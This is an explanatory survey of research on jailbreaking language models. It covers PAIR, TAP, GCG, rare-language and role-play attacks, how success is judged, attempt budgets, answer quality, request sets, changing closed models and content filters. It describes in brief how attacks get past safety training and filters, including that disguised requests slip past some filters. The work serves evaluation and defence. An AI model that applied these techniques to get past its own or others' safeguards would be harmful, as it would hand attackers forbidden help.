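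Many of the other attacks are variants of earlier ones. TAP is a more efficient version of PAIR, and at least four of the 17 attacks in the comparison modify existing jailbreaks. Combining attacks also dates back to at least 2023, when Wei and colleagues found that combinations were the strongest attacks and suggested that they might be the hardest to defend against. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists separately can succeed together, on the theory that safety training did not cover the combination. A variant can still be useful to a developer who thought the original problem was fixed, but it does not further explain why models fail.

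Recent studies suggest that adaptable attacks stay effective longer than fixed prompts. On Llama 3.1, the popular role-play prompts failed completely, while LAA and two attacks that use the model's weights, GCG and AutoDAN, succeeded 9 to 16 percentage points more often than plain questions. PAIR and TAP succeeded only 2 to 4 points more often, too little to call them effective on that model. They did much better on GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but both models date from 2023, so the results don't establish which families of attack still work on the closed models sold in 2026.

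## How do the papers measure success, and do the numbers hold?

The simplest way to judge replies is keyword matching, which checks them for stock refusal phrases. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result on the same text. However, a model under attack often neither refuses nor answers. It may produce gibberish, repeat the request, or agree enthusiastically and then offer nothing useful, and keyword matching counts all of these as successful attacks.

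When a model is the judge instead, its verdict depends on the criterion it is given. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven attack papers whose judges variously checked whether a reply avoided refusing, answered the request, was harmful or broke a company's policy. Two judges using different criteria can therefore disagree without either making a mistake, for example about a reply that is abusive but doesn't answer the request, or one that is polite but contains everything the attacker wanted.

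A rubric judge scores several qualities separately and combines the scores. The best known is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed to measure how much a reply would help the attacker. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal (1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is

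$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Suppose a reply does not refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness. These ratings become 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is their average, 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both. The average score over many requests is not a success rate in the usual sense, because 0.5 could mean half the requests got perfect answers or all of them got mediocre ones.

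### Empty jailbreaks

Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in 2023 that translating requests into a rare language, Scots Gaelic, worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, and they printed part of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read GPT-4's replies in full. Most were vacuous or incoherent, and the ones about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on. Several other published attacks gave similarly poor results. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 between the two tests, so the original replies could have been better. Still, a judge that only looked for refusals would have counted the useless replies as successes.

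To find out how common this problem was, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and took the middle rating for each reply. The replies came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safeguards. The team added Dolphin because few jailbreaks worked on the other three, leaving too few harmful replies to test the judges. The table compares some of the automatic judges with the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

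| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| The judge from the PAIR paper | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The last column compares how the judge and the people ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Keyword matching overrated replies by almost half the scale and tended to rank less effective attacks above more effective ones. Overrating every attack equally would not have changed the ranking.

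This test comes from the same team as StrongREJECT, which is a reason for caution. But HarmBench's classifier, which another team built, did almost as well, so an evaluator does not seem to need StrongREJECT's rubric to agree with people.

Souly and colleagues then used the rubric to score 37 attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1. Most scored well below what their original papers had reported, and only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. The most effective attacks were PAIR and one that has a language model write persuasive arguments. But when the team took the best of the 37 for each request, the average on GPT-4o was 0.95, so someone willing to try them all could still get a good answer to almost any request.

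### Three judges, one experiment

The choice of judge can still reverse a paper's conclusion. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) ran eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests and judged the results by keyword matching, with a trained classifier and with StrongREJECT's rubric. It used three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), giving 150 request-model pairs per attack.

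Attacks in rare languages succeeded in 144 of the 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, 94 (62.7%) under the classifier and 4 (2.7%) under the rubric. They ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Much of the gap comes from replies that neither refused the request nor helped with it. Of the 50 final replies from Vicuna that the team inspected, 31 translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

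These figures are weak evidence about rare-language attacks on closed models, which are usually much larger and probably better at reading Zulu or Hmong. The experiment does show how badly a judge can fail on one type of reply, which any model could produce.

Researchers also can't solve the problem by picking the strictest judge, because no judge was strictest on every attack. DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, scored 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric. Persuasive prompts scored highest under the rubric, at 52.7%, but only 6.7% under the classifier. That rubric score may be unreliable, because Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the replies. Nguyen and colleagues also did not check the rubric's ratings against human labels, so their results show that the judges disagree but not which is right.

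### How judge errors distort a rate

Human labels let researchers calculate how much a judge's errors change the success rate. Huang and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 60 harmful questions against GPT-4o mini, discarded the refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining replies. They counted a reply as a success only if it reflected an understanding of the request and answered it completely. They then tried several existing judges on the same replies, including GPT-4o mini with HarmBench's written instructions, which is a different judge from HarmBench's trained classifier.

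People agreed with 52.68% of the successes that judge reported (its precision). The judge found 80.82% of the real successes (its recall) and labelled 79.70% of all replies correctly (its accuracy). These three figures are enough to calculate the true success rate and the rate the judge would have reported.

Call the true rate $t$ and the reported rate $r$. The replies that the judge correctly counted as successes make up $0.8082t$ of the total, by the definition of recall, and $0.5268r$, by the definition of precision. Setting these equal gives $r = 1.534t$. The judge's errors, 20.30% of all replies, consist of the successes it missed and the failures it counted as successes:

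$$0.1918t + 0.4732r = 0.2030$$

Substituting for $r$ gives $t = 22.1\%$ and $r = 33.9\%$. The judge would have reported about 34% when the true rate was about 22%. With 330 replies, the percentages correspond to these counts:

| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 59 | 53 | 112 |
| Judge: failure | 14 | 204 | 218 |
| Total | 73 | 257 | 330 |

The sample leaves out refusals, so the 22% is not the success rate of the 11 attacks. Including refusals would lower both the reported rate and the true rate, but the reported rate would still be about one and a half times the true rate if the judge recognised every refusal.

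The size of the error also depends on how well an attack works. This judge wrongly counted 53 of the 257 failures, or 21%, as successes, so an attack that never worked could still score 21% on replies like these. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, a true success rate of 10% would be measured as about 27%, and a true rate of 90% as about 75%. Overestimating weak attacks and underestimating strong ones makes the difference between them look smaller. In practice, error rates also vary between attacks, which can change their ranking.

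A judge can be right about most replies and still be useless for detecting successful jailbreaks. One method, which combined keyword matching with the safety classifier Llama Guard, found none of the 73 successes but was still 77.88% accurate because most of the replies were failures. The judge from *JailbreakRadar*, a comparison of 17 attacks by Chu and colleagues, had the opposite problem. Its precision and recall imply that it counted 305 of the 330 replies (92%) as successes. Some of the difference comes from its broader definition of success, which includes partial answers and even a willingness to help. Even so, the success rates in *JailbreakRadar* are probably much higher than they would be with a judge that required a complete answer.

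StrongREJECT's rubric also did poorly here, finding only 25.71% of the successful attacks. Its figures are consistent with a reported success rate of about 8%. Huang and colleagues blamed its abstract criteria. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, later applied the same rubric to the same replies with a different judge model, a version of Qwen with its refusals removed, and accuracy rose from 80.89% to 93.0%. The criteria were therefore probably not the main problem. A paper that reports only "we used StrongREJECT" omits the judge model, which can matter as much as the rubric.

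Huang and colleagues also proposed a judge, JailMeter, which extracts the relevant parts of a reply before deciding. They reported 97.27% accuracy on these 330 replies. In Mu's comparison, which used the same model for every judge that needed one, first place went instead to JADES, a judge that breaks the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. JADES was right about 95.2% of the replies and wrongly counted only 3.9% of the failures as successes. Mu points out that the two human-labelled datasets in the comparison came from the teams behind JADES and JailMeter, so the labels may favour those teams' ideas of success. The labels are also open to dispute because annotators sometimes disagree about whether a partial answer is a success.

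### How many attempts did the attack get?

The response budget, the number of attempts an attack gets at each request, can raise a success rate without any improvement in the attack. Papers often count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

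$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Attempts per request | 1% chance each time | 5% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |

An attack that works one time in twenty can appear in an abstract as 99.4% effective if the paper counts any success in 100 independent attempts. That figure describes the threat fairly if an attacker can try 100 times and recognise a good answer, but comparing it with another attack's single-attempt rate is misleading.

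Real attacks do not fit the formula exactly. PAIR uses each failure to revise its prompt, so its attempts are not independent. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the other half can never succeed. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 5%, but 100 attempts succeed on only about half of the requests, instead of the 99.4% given by the formula. Researchers therefore have to measure the 100-attempt rate, because they can't reliably calculate it from a published one-attempt rate.

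Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts without using an attack. They sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests, unaltered, 100 times each, at their software's default randomness setting. A single attempt had produced no successes under any of their three judges. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. One of the researchers read the replies and, without formal criteria, estimated the rate at about 42%. An attack that uses 100 attempts should therefore have to beat plain requests repeated 100 times. A paper that compares it with a single plain request counts the effect of repetition as part of the attack's success.

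The ranking of two attacks can also depend on how many attempts each is allowed. On Vicuna, under the rubric, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time and DeepInception 32%. Rewriting had five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had one attempt. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks at most five replies, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also left rewriting with one starting point instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The team ran each version only once.

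Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that over 50 independent attempts, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would credit an attack with breaking 39.5% of requests even if it broke none. Even JADES, which has a 3.9% error rate on replies that are not refusals, would wrongly credit about 55% of requests after 20 such replies per request. The actual inflation should be smaller, because real errors are unlikely to be fully independent and judges recognise most refusals correctly. Still, a judge that is accurate enough for single replies may be too error-prone for an attack that makes dozens of attempts.

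### The best version of an attack

Many attacks have settings, such as the kind of story they tell or the number of rounds they run, and papers tend to report the best combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue that this overstates how well an attack typically works and understates how many requests it can break across all its settings. They tested 100 HarmBench requests on small open models, using nine versions of PAIR and 36 versions of bijection learning, which teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code.

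| Attack and model | Average version | Best version | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3 0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning on Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The last column shows the share of requests on which at least one version worked. That share is 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best single version's. Maple and colleagues conclude that different versions work on different requests, so a developer who fixes only the published version would leave many vulnerabilities unfixed.

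That conclusion needs another test, because trying 36 versions also means making 36 attempts. Repeating the best version 36 times might have succeeded on just as many requests, but Maple and colleagues did not try this. Each added version is also another chance for the judge to count a failure as a success. In the bijection results, the best version on all three models left all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, so the request was not in code. The team reports no success rate for plain requests, so it is hard to tell how much of the 81% on Mistral came from the attack and how much from weak protection in the model.

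A real attacker would use the best version of an attack, which is an argument for reporting the best result. Maple and colleagues accept that this result is meaningful, but reply that an attacker could also use several versions, and that two attacks with the same best result are different threats if one works at most settings and the other only after a long search. They did not test closed models because trying every version through a paid interface would have cost too much. Researchers who study closed models have the same reason to test only a few versions.

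### Are the answers any good?

A reply can be detailed and convincing and still be wrong. Checking is hard, because few researchers can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and testing them is out of the question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

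$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

The calculation leaves out questions that the model still refused, so an attack is not penalised twice for failing to get an answer.

The team tested eight attacks. PAIR caused the largest loss, with a tax of 92% on school mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 93.9% of these questions right, so a tax of that size would leave it with about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long input with examples, barely reduced accuracy. Undoing the refusals directly, by changing the model's instructions or training it further, also preserved accuracy, so the model still had the knowledge and the attacks caused the losses. Attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes, and the tax was no lower for larger models.

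For a closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team relied on Anthropic's own safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to involve bombs or drugs, which Claude usually refused, and used versions about unicorns and potions as a control. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the problems, but accuracy dropped by up to 26% across the attacks tested. Part of that drop may be ordinary inconsistency in Claude's answers, because the team kept only problems that Claude had solved correctly in the harmless version. The drop was much smaller than the worst ones on Llama.

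Souly and colleagues had found a similar effect using a different method. They gave jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model that does not refuse, and jailbroken versions of harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals also tended to make the answers worse.

PAIR was among the most useful attacks under StrongREJECT's rubric but the most damaging in the mathematics test. Two explanations could both be partly right. One is that the rubric measures how convincing an answer is, and a wrong answer can be convincing. The other is that mathematics exaggerates the damage. PAIR rewrites the text around a question, and Nikolić and colleagues told it to leave the question itself alone. If it changed a number anyway, even a small change would ruin a mathematics problem but might not matter in a request for a phishing email. Huang and colleagues raise a related objection,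 that mathematics and biology questions may not represent what malicious users ask for.

There is direct evidence that judges count convincing false answers as successful jailbreaks. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 replies from models that had chosen to give a false answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT's rubric accepted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, a plain model judge accepted 57.8%, and the paper's own judge, which checks each step of an answer against web searches, accepted 42.2%. Nobody verified that every reply was false, so some of those acceptances may be correct.

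The same team used the new web-checking judge to check replies that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 51.0% of the sample from JailbreakBench, 34.7% from WildGuardMix and 22.1% from GPTFuzz, but none from JailbreakQR, which three people had labelled reply by reply. The samples were small (49 to 77 replies each), and a rejection shows only that two imperfect methods disagreed. On a separate test against human labels, StrongREJECT's rubric was slightly more accurate than the new judge (92.0% against 91.6%). But agreement with human labels may be a poor guide to correctness if the labellers could not check the facts either.

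Judging responses by whether they are correct or useful would miss some failures. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that for some requests, such as sexual material involving children or instructions for weapons of mass destruction, a model fails if it does anything other than refuse. For harassment, the text itself can do the harm, so its accuracy hardly matters.

### What the papers ask for

A poor list of requests can distort the success rate even if the judge is perfect. A language model wrote most of AdvBench, the set that papers reuse most, and Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 requests ask for instructions to make a bomb. An attack that exploits a single weakness on that subject can therefore score 24 successes. Many researchers use a selection of 50 requests meant to remove such duplicates, but the list that Nguyen and colleagues print still includes three requests about making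 bombs and three about breaking into government databases.

Some requests in other sets don't belong there. One question asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Another asks for ideas about using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 answers it without any jailbreak. A third asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which should not be in any model's training data. Questions that models answer without a jailbreak inflate the success rate. Impossible questions lower it, or raise it if a made-up answer counts as a success. Sending the same requests without a jailbreak exposes the questions that models already answer, but not the impossible ones.

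StrongREJECT's set of 313 requests avoids most of these faults. It includes only requests that are distinct, answerable and refused by current models. They are also questions that a person with internet access could give a good answer to within an hour, which makes the replies easy to mark and safe to publish. A high score therefore shows that the model helped with something its developer forbids, but it does not show that the attacker got anything they could not have found with a search engine.

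Small sets of requests also make the success rates imprecise. By Souly and colleagues' method, a set of 313 requests gives a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points at 90% confidence. For 50 requests the margin is about 12 points, so two attacks that score 60% and 70% on separate sets of 50 may be equally good. Duplicates widen the true margin, because a researcher learns less from 24 requests about bombs than from 24 unrelated ones.

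### When can two success rates be compared?

A paper that announces a new attack usually claims that it beats earlier ones, and a paper that tests several models usually ranks them by safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence often does not support either kind of claim. The team, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, draws on measurement theory from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to ask whether two test scores measure the same thing. They argue that some comparisons are between different kinds of quantities, and that some rely on measurements that do not capture what they are supposed to.

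The results above contain both faults. A rate that counts any success in 90 attempts and a rate from a single attempt measure different things, even if every reply is labelled correctly. Rates for rare-language attacks scored by keyword matching have the second fault, because the judge was supposed to detect harmful help but instead detected the absence of an apology. Using the same judge for every attack does not fix the second fault if that judge makes more mistakes on one attack's replies than on another's. A fair comparison needs the same requests, the same definition of success, comparable budgets and a judge tested on the kinds of reply that each attack produces. For closed models it also needs the same version of the target, which outsiders often cannot confirm.

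The usual defence of crude measurements is that a jailbreak paper can be right about its main point without a precise success rate. If a developer says that a model will not give instructions for a certain crime, one complete set of instructions disproves the claim, whether the attack works 20% or 60% of the time. The evidence largely supports this defence. Under StrongREJECT, a much stricter judge than keyword matching, the best of 37 attacks still got nearly perfect scores on GPT-4o. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that a single successful example demonstrates a vulnerability.

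The defence does not extend to claims about how often an attack works, which of two attacks is better, or whether a new model is safer than the last one, which all need comparable rates. The defence also fails if nobody has read the example. The Scots Gaelic paper printed only part of a reply, and the full replies in the later test were useless. A judge that counts 21% of failed replies as successes could give an attack a 21% success rate even if it produced no real jailbreaks.

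## What can be learned from attacking a system that outsiders cannot inspect?

A researcher who could judge perfectly whether a reply contained harmful help would still not know what had produced the reply. With a closed model, the researcher knows only a product name and a date, and the developer can change the product without changing its name.

### The model behind the name

AIM, a popular role-play jailbreak, gave very different results depending on when researchers tried it. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) tested it on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which answered 78% and 31% of the sensitive questions, respectively. GPT-3.5 barely changed between versions, going from 100% to 96%. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues recorded a 0% success rate on later versions of both models. The two teams used different requests and judges,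 but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because AIM still succeeded 90% of the time in JailbreakBench on Vicuna, an open model whose weights no company can replace without researchers knowing.

JailbreakBench used the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which seems to have been unusually resistant to jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks from the main online communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions but stopped working on the November one. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) also found the November version the hardest to jailbreak, but its successor was easier. A team that tested only the November version could have concluded that OpenAI had largely fixed the problem. The default version of GPT-4 was more vulnerable than a later one that customers could have selected.

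A paper can reduce this problem by naming a dated version of the model. Chu and colleagues also reran their attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, every attack except PAIR became less effective over time, while results on GPT-4 were steadier. Small changes continued even after the GPT-3.5 name pointed to a fixed version, and the team suspected that OpenAI was still adjusting it. Randomness in a model's replies could also explain small changes, so a researcher would have to repeat each test many times to distinguish it from a change in the model.

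Once a developer retires a model version, outsiders can no longer repeat tests on it. A developer can also cut a study short by closing the researcher's account, since hundreds of harmful requests look much the same whether they come from a researcher or a criminal.

Some researchers may not be testing the model they name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. The team audited three of these services and found that their safety behaviour was unpredictable and that 45.83% of the model identity tests failed. A jailbreak paper that relied on such a service might have attacked a different model from the one it names.

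### What stopped the request?

Most papers report attacks made through the API, but most of the public uses a chat page, where the developer writes the system prompt and the filters may differ. A success rate measured on one may not apply to the other.

*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) shows how hard it can be to explain a change in a closed model's behavior. The team finished preliminary tests on Google's Gemini Pro before 15 February 2024 and went to the online version on 21 February to collect examples. Some of the jailbreaks no longer worked, and Gemini also refused some harmless requests. The team suspected that Google had noticed the problem. But if the preliminary tests used the API, it may have behaved differently from the online version all along.

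Shen and colleagues took jailbreaks that had stopped working on GPT-3.5 and attached harmless questions to them, such as what 1 + 1 is. The model still refused, so it was reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question. The team suspected an undisclosed safeguard, but the test can't distinguish a filter from further safety training that taught the model to recognise famous jailbreaks. Three jailbreaks from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time.

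Hidden safeguards also make it unclear what counts as a success. *Speak Out of Turn* presents ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI's moderation system had blocked from being shared, and treats the blocks as proof that the attack worked. The blocks are reasonable evidence that the model wrote something harmful, but weaker evidence that the product's safeguards failed, since one of them had detected the conversations.

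When a closed system refuses a request, outsiders learn only that something blocked it. They learn more from a harmful answer, which shows that every safeguard in the attacker's way failed that time, though not how many safeguards there were.

### Attacks on a model with filters

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system whose filters they could inspect. One filter checked each prompt before it reached the model and usually checked the reply too. They ran ten attacks, including PAIR and TAP, against seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and five small open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). The test set had 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

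The team tested six filters separately. Four were existing safety tools: OpenAI's moderation tool, Meta's Llama Guard and PromptGuard, and InjecGuard, which is designed to flag fewer harmless prompts than PromptGuard. The fifth, GradSafe, checks only the prompt and uses a model's gradients to recognise jailbreaks. The sixth was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a detector. They found that nearly every attack technique could be detected by at least one filter, and concluded that earlier papers may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

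The table shows how often two of the attacks on GPT-4o went undetected and how often each filter flagged harmless requests. CodeChameleon hides a request inside a programming task.

| Filter | CodeChameleon undetected | TAP undetected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 41% | 35% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 13% | 28% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 0% | 63% | 6% |
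| GradSafe | 100% | 21% | 12% |
| o3 | 2% | 2% | 14% |

PromptGuard caught every attack in the table, but it also flagged every harmless request, so no company could use it this way. The best evidence for the team's conclusion comes from o3, which missed at most 6% of the requests for any attack on the two closed models. It flagged 14% of the harmless requests, but many of these were chosen to look suspicious, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, so it would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic. It was also slow and fairly expensive, taking about seven seconds and costing one cent per conversation, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

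The undetected rates are not success rates. They include requests that the model refused or answered harmlessly, which a filter has no reason to stop. Xin and colleagues define a successful jailbreak as one that produces a harmful answer and gets past both checks, but their main tables report the two parts separately. If $s$ is the share of requests that get a harmful answer and $u$ is the share that go undetected, the share that do both is at least

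$$s + u - 1$$

and at most the smaller of $s$ and $u$. Without a filter, CodeChameleon succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4o. With OpenAI's moderation tool, 41% went undetected, so between 12% and 41% of requests would have produced a harmful answer that the tool missed. For o3, the maximum is 2%. A few entries in the full tables can't be right, including one in which PromptGuard catches 99% of PAIR's prompts to GPT-4o but lets 29% through.

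The results also provide little evidence about adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they face. Most of the attacks tested were designed to get past a model's safety training, not these filters, so adaptive attacks might do better. Xin and colleagues observed that attacks that disguised their meaning got past some filters more often, and acknowledged that a limited budget kept them from trying attacks more extensively.

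Detection in this system doesn't show what protects any particular product. A company might train a better filter on its own customers' conversations, screen only a few subjects, or tolerate more missed attacks to avoid annoying its users. It might also filter the chat page but not the API. OpenAI could have been screening GPT-4o's replies before they reached the researchers, in which case the success rates "without a filter" would already reflect OpenAI's own filtering.

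### Saving the evidence

Researchers can save a closed model's replies even though they can't preserve the model itself. JailbreakBench keeps a public archive of attack artefacts, which consist of the exact prompts, the replies, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of queries. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues started the archive because many papers were published without their prompts or code, or depended on commercial models that kept changing. The benchmark also fixes a set of 100 harmful requests, turns off the randomness in the models' replies and records the date of each evaluation.

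The team also chose an open model, Llama 3 70B, as the judge because GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI could change it. Llama agreed with human experts on 90.7% of a test set, and GPT-4 on 90.3%.

Saved replies let other researchers check old results with a better judge, even after the original model is no longer available. Wu and colleagues were able to recheck a sample of JailbreakBench's replies because the replies were public.

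Saved prompts are less durable. After the team released the archive, the success rate of GCG suffixes on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches, the team thought. Almost all of the drop must have been on GPT-3.5, where the rate had been 47%, because the rate on GPT-4 was already 4%. A model that resists old prompts may still be vulnerable to new ones made by the same method.

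### Rebuilding the attacks

Another way to check a paper is to rebuild its attack and run it again. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Jailbreak Foundry*. One model read the paper and wrote a plan, a second wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average. The team rebuilt 30 attacks, counting variants, and ran each one on the same model and type of requests as the original paper, with the same judge where possible. All 30 attacks targeted closed models: GPT-4o for 19, GPT-4 for nine, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for one each.

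On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rates. Individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. The average gap, ignoring direction, was just under 6 points, and 18 of the 30 results were within 5 points of the published rate.

The comparison slightly favoured the papers. The team gave rebuilt attacks an extra round of repairs if they scored more than 10 points below the published rate, but not if they scored too high. The repairs reduced the average shortfall for six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the overall average would still have been close to the published rates, at about 1.5 points below instead of slightly above.

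This is good evidence that the published rates were mostly real and repeatable. It doesn't show that the answers were harmful, because a rerun with the same judge can repeat that judge's mistakes. The team had to choose models that were still available and papers that used requests from AdvBench or JailbreakBench, so the results may not hold for the rest of the literature.

Rebuilding attacks from a paper's text alone was less reliable. For five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the models had only the text and 86.3% when they also had the original code. The published average was 77.0%. When someone fails to repeat a jailbreak, the developer may have fixed the model, or the paper may have left out a detail, sometimes deliberately.

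Fang and colleagues then tested all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. The average success rate on GPT-4o was 74.5%. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had tested many attacks under one set of rules with their toolkit, PandaGuard, and reported a rate below 3% for GPT-4o without added defences. Several of PandaGuard's attacks were old fixed prompts, and a small open model wrote the attacks that required a second model. The team also counted a reply as a success only if the judge gave it the highest score. Shared rules make results comparable within each study, but they don't establish a single success rate for GPT-4o across studies.

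### The model or its surroundings?

When an attack on a closed language model stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or something around it now blocks the attack. The model comes as part of a system, which may process the user's input, screen the model's output and change without notice. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider this problem more serious than poor records, and better records would not solve it. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken many defences for image classifiers. In that older field, researchers knew how a model worked and could design the strongest attack they could think of against it.

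A filter that recognises one family of prompts may miss the next, and it gives no protection when another company uses the same model without it. A model that has become more robust would keep its protection in both cases. Rando and colleagues accept that added safeguards protect users, but they argue that complex and secret systems prevent the rigorous, adaptive tests needed to measure that protection. They think developers may be making progress against typical attacks, but they see little progress against the best possible attack.

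The opposing case is that attackers face the whole product and don't care which part fails. Xin and colleagues argue that testing a model without its filters can therefore exaggerate the danger. Rando and colleagues also consider the view that the field looks less successful now because it has taken on a real problem. Researchers on image classifiers often limited the attacker to tiny changes, which made results easy to compare but did not represent what a real attacker could do. A criminal would have to attack a closed product with unknown defences, even though such a product is harder to study.

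Rando and colleagues' proposal is compatible with this view. They want each paper to state whether it aims to find real security problems or to improve scientific understanding, and to be judged by that aim. They think a security paper can be valuable if it shows that a product produces harmful content, even if it doesn't measure the harm precisely. For papers aimed at scientific understanding, they recommend narrower problems with clear definitions.

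A team that gets dangerous instructions from a product has found a real security problem, whether the model or a filter failed. But the team needs more evidence to claim that safety training failed in a particular way. An open model is a better place to look for that evidence because researchers can remove the filters and inspect the weights. In 2023, Wei and colleagues based their two explanations of jailbreaks on experiments with closed models. The same experiments would be harder to interpret on OpenAI's current products because those products have separate safety checks.

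## Is another jailbreak paper worth writing?

Javier Rando, the first author of the position paper that asks teams to state their aims, thinks researchers should avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, his essay making this case, was written for the ICLR 2025 blog track. He treats refusal as a security feature and jailbreaks as a tool for testing it. He thinks the early papers were valuable because they showed that refusals fail when an attacker manipulates the input. He also values GCG and the methods that use one language model to attack another, because they introduced new ways to attack models at scale.

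Rando criticizes most of the work that followed. He separates papers that find a new vulnerability from papers that find a better way to exploit a known one, and thinks the second kind has little academic interest. In his typical example, a paper slightly changes a method already known to work on a model and reports a success rate 5% higher. He sees this most often with role play, where people keep inventing new fictional scenarios.

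The distinction is less strict than it sounds, because Rando counts automation among the important advances, even though PAIR and similar methods automated persuasion and role play that ChatGPT's users already knew about. He therefore seems to accept a known weakness if the paper makes it much easier to exploit. A gain of five percentage points does not do that, and it may not be real, since it amounts to two or three extra successes on a set of 50 requests. Even well-cited jailbreak studies make invalid comparisons, and Chouldechova and colleagues took their examples from such studies.

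### ImageNet, buffer overflows and an old yardstick

Rando calls jailbreaks "a new ImageNet competition". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for years researchers competed to classify them most accurately. They all used the same photographs and the same correct labels, so everyone could see in 2012 how far a deep neural network had outperformed its rivals. Jailbreak papers, by contrast, use different requests, judges and response budgets, so their scores often cannot be compared.

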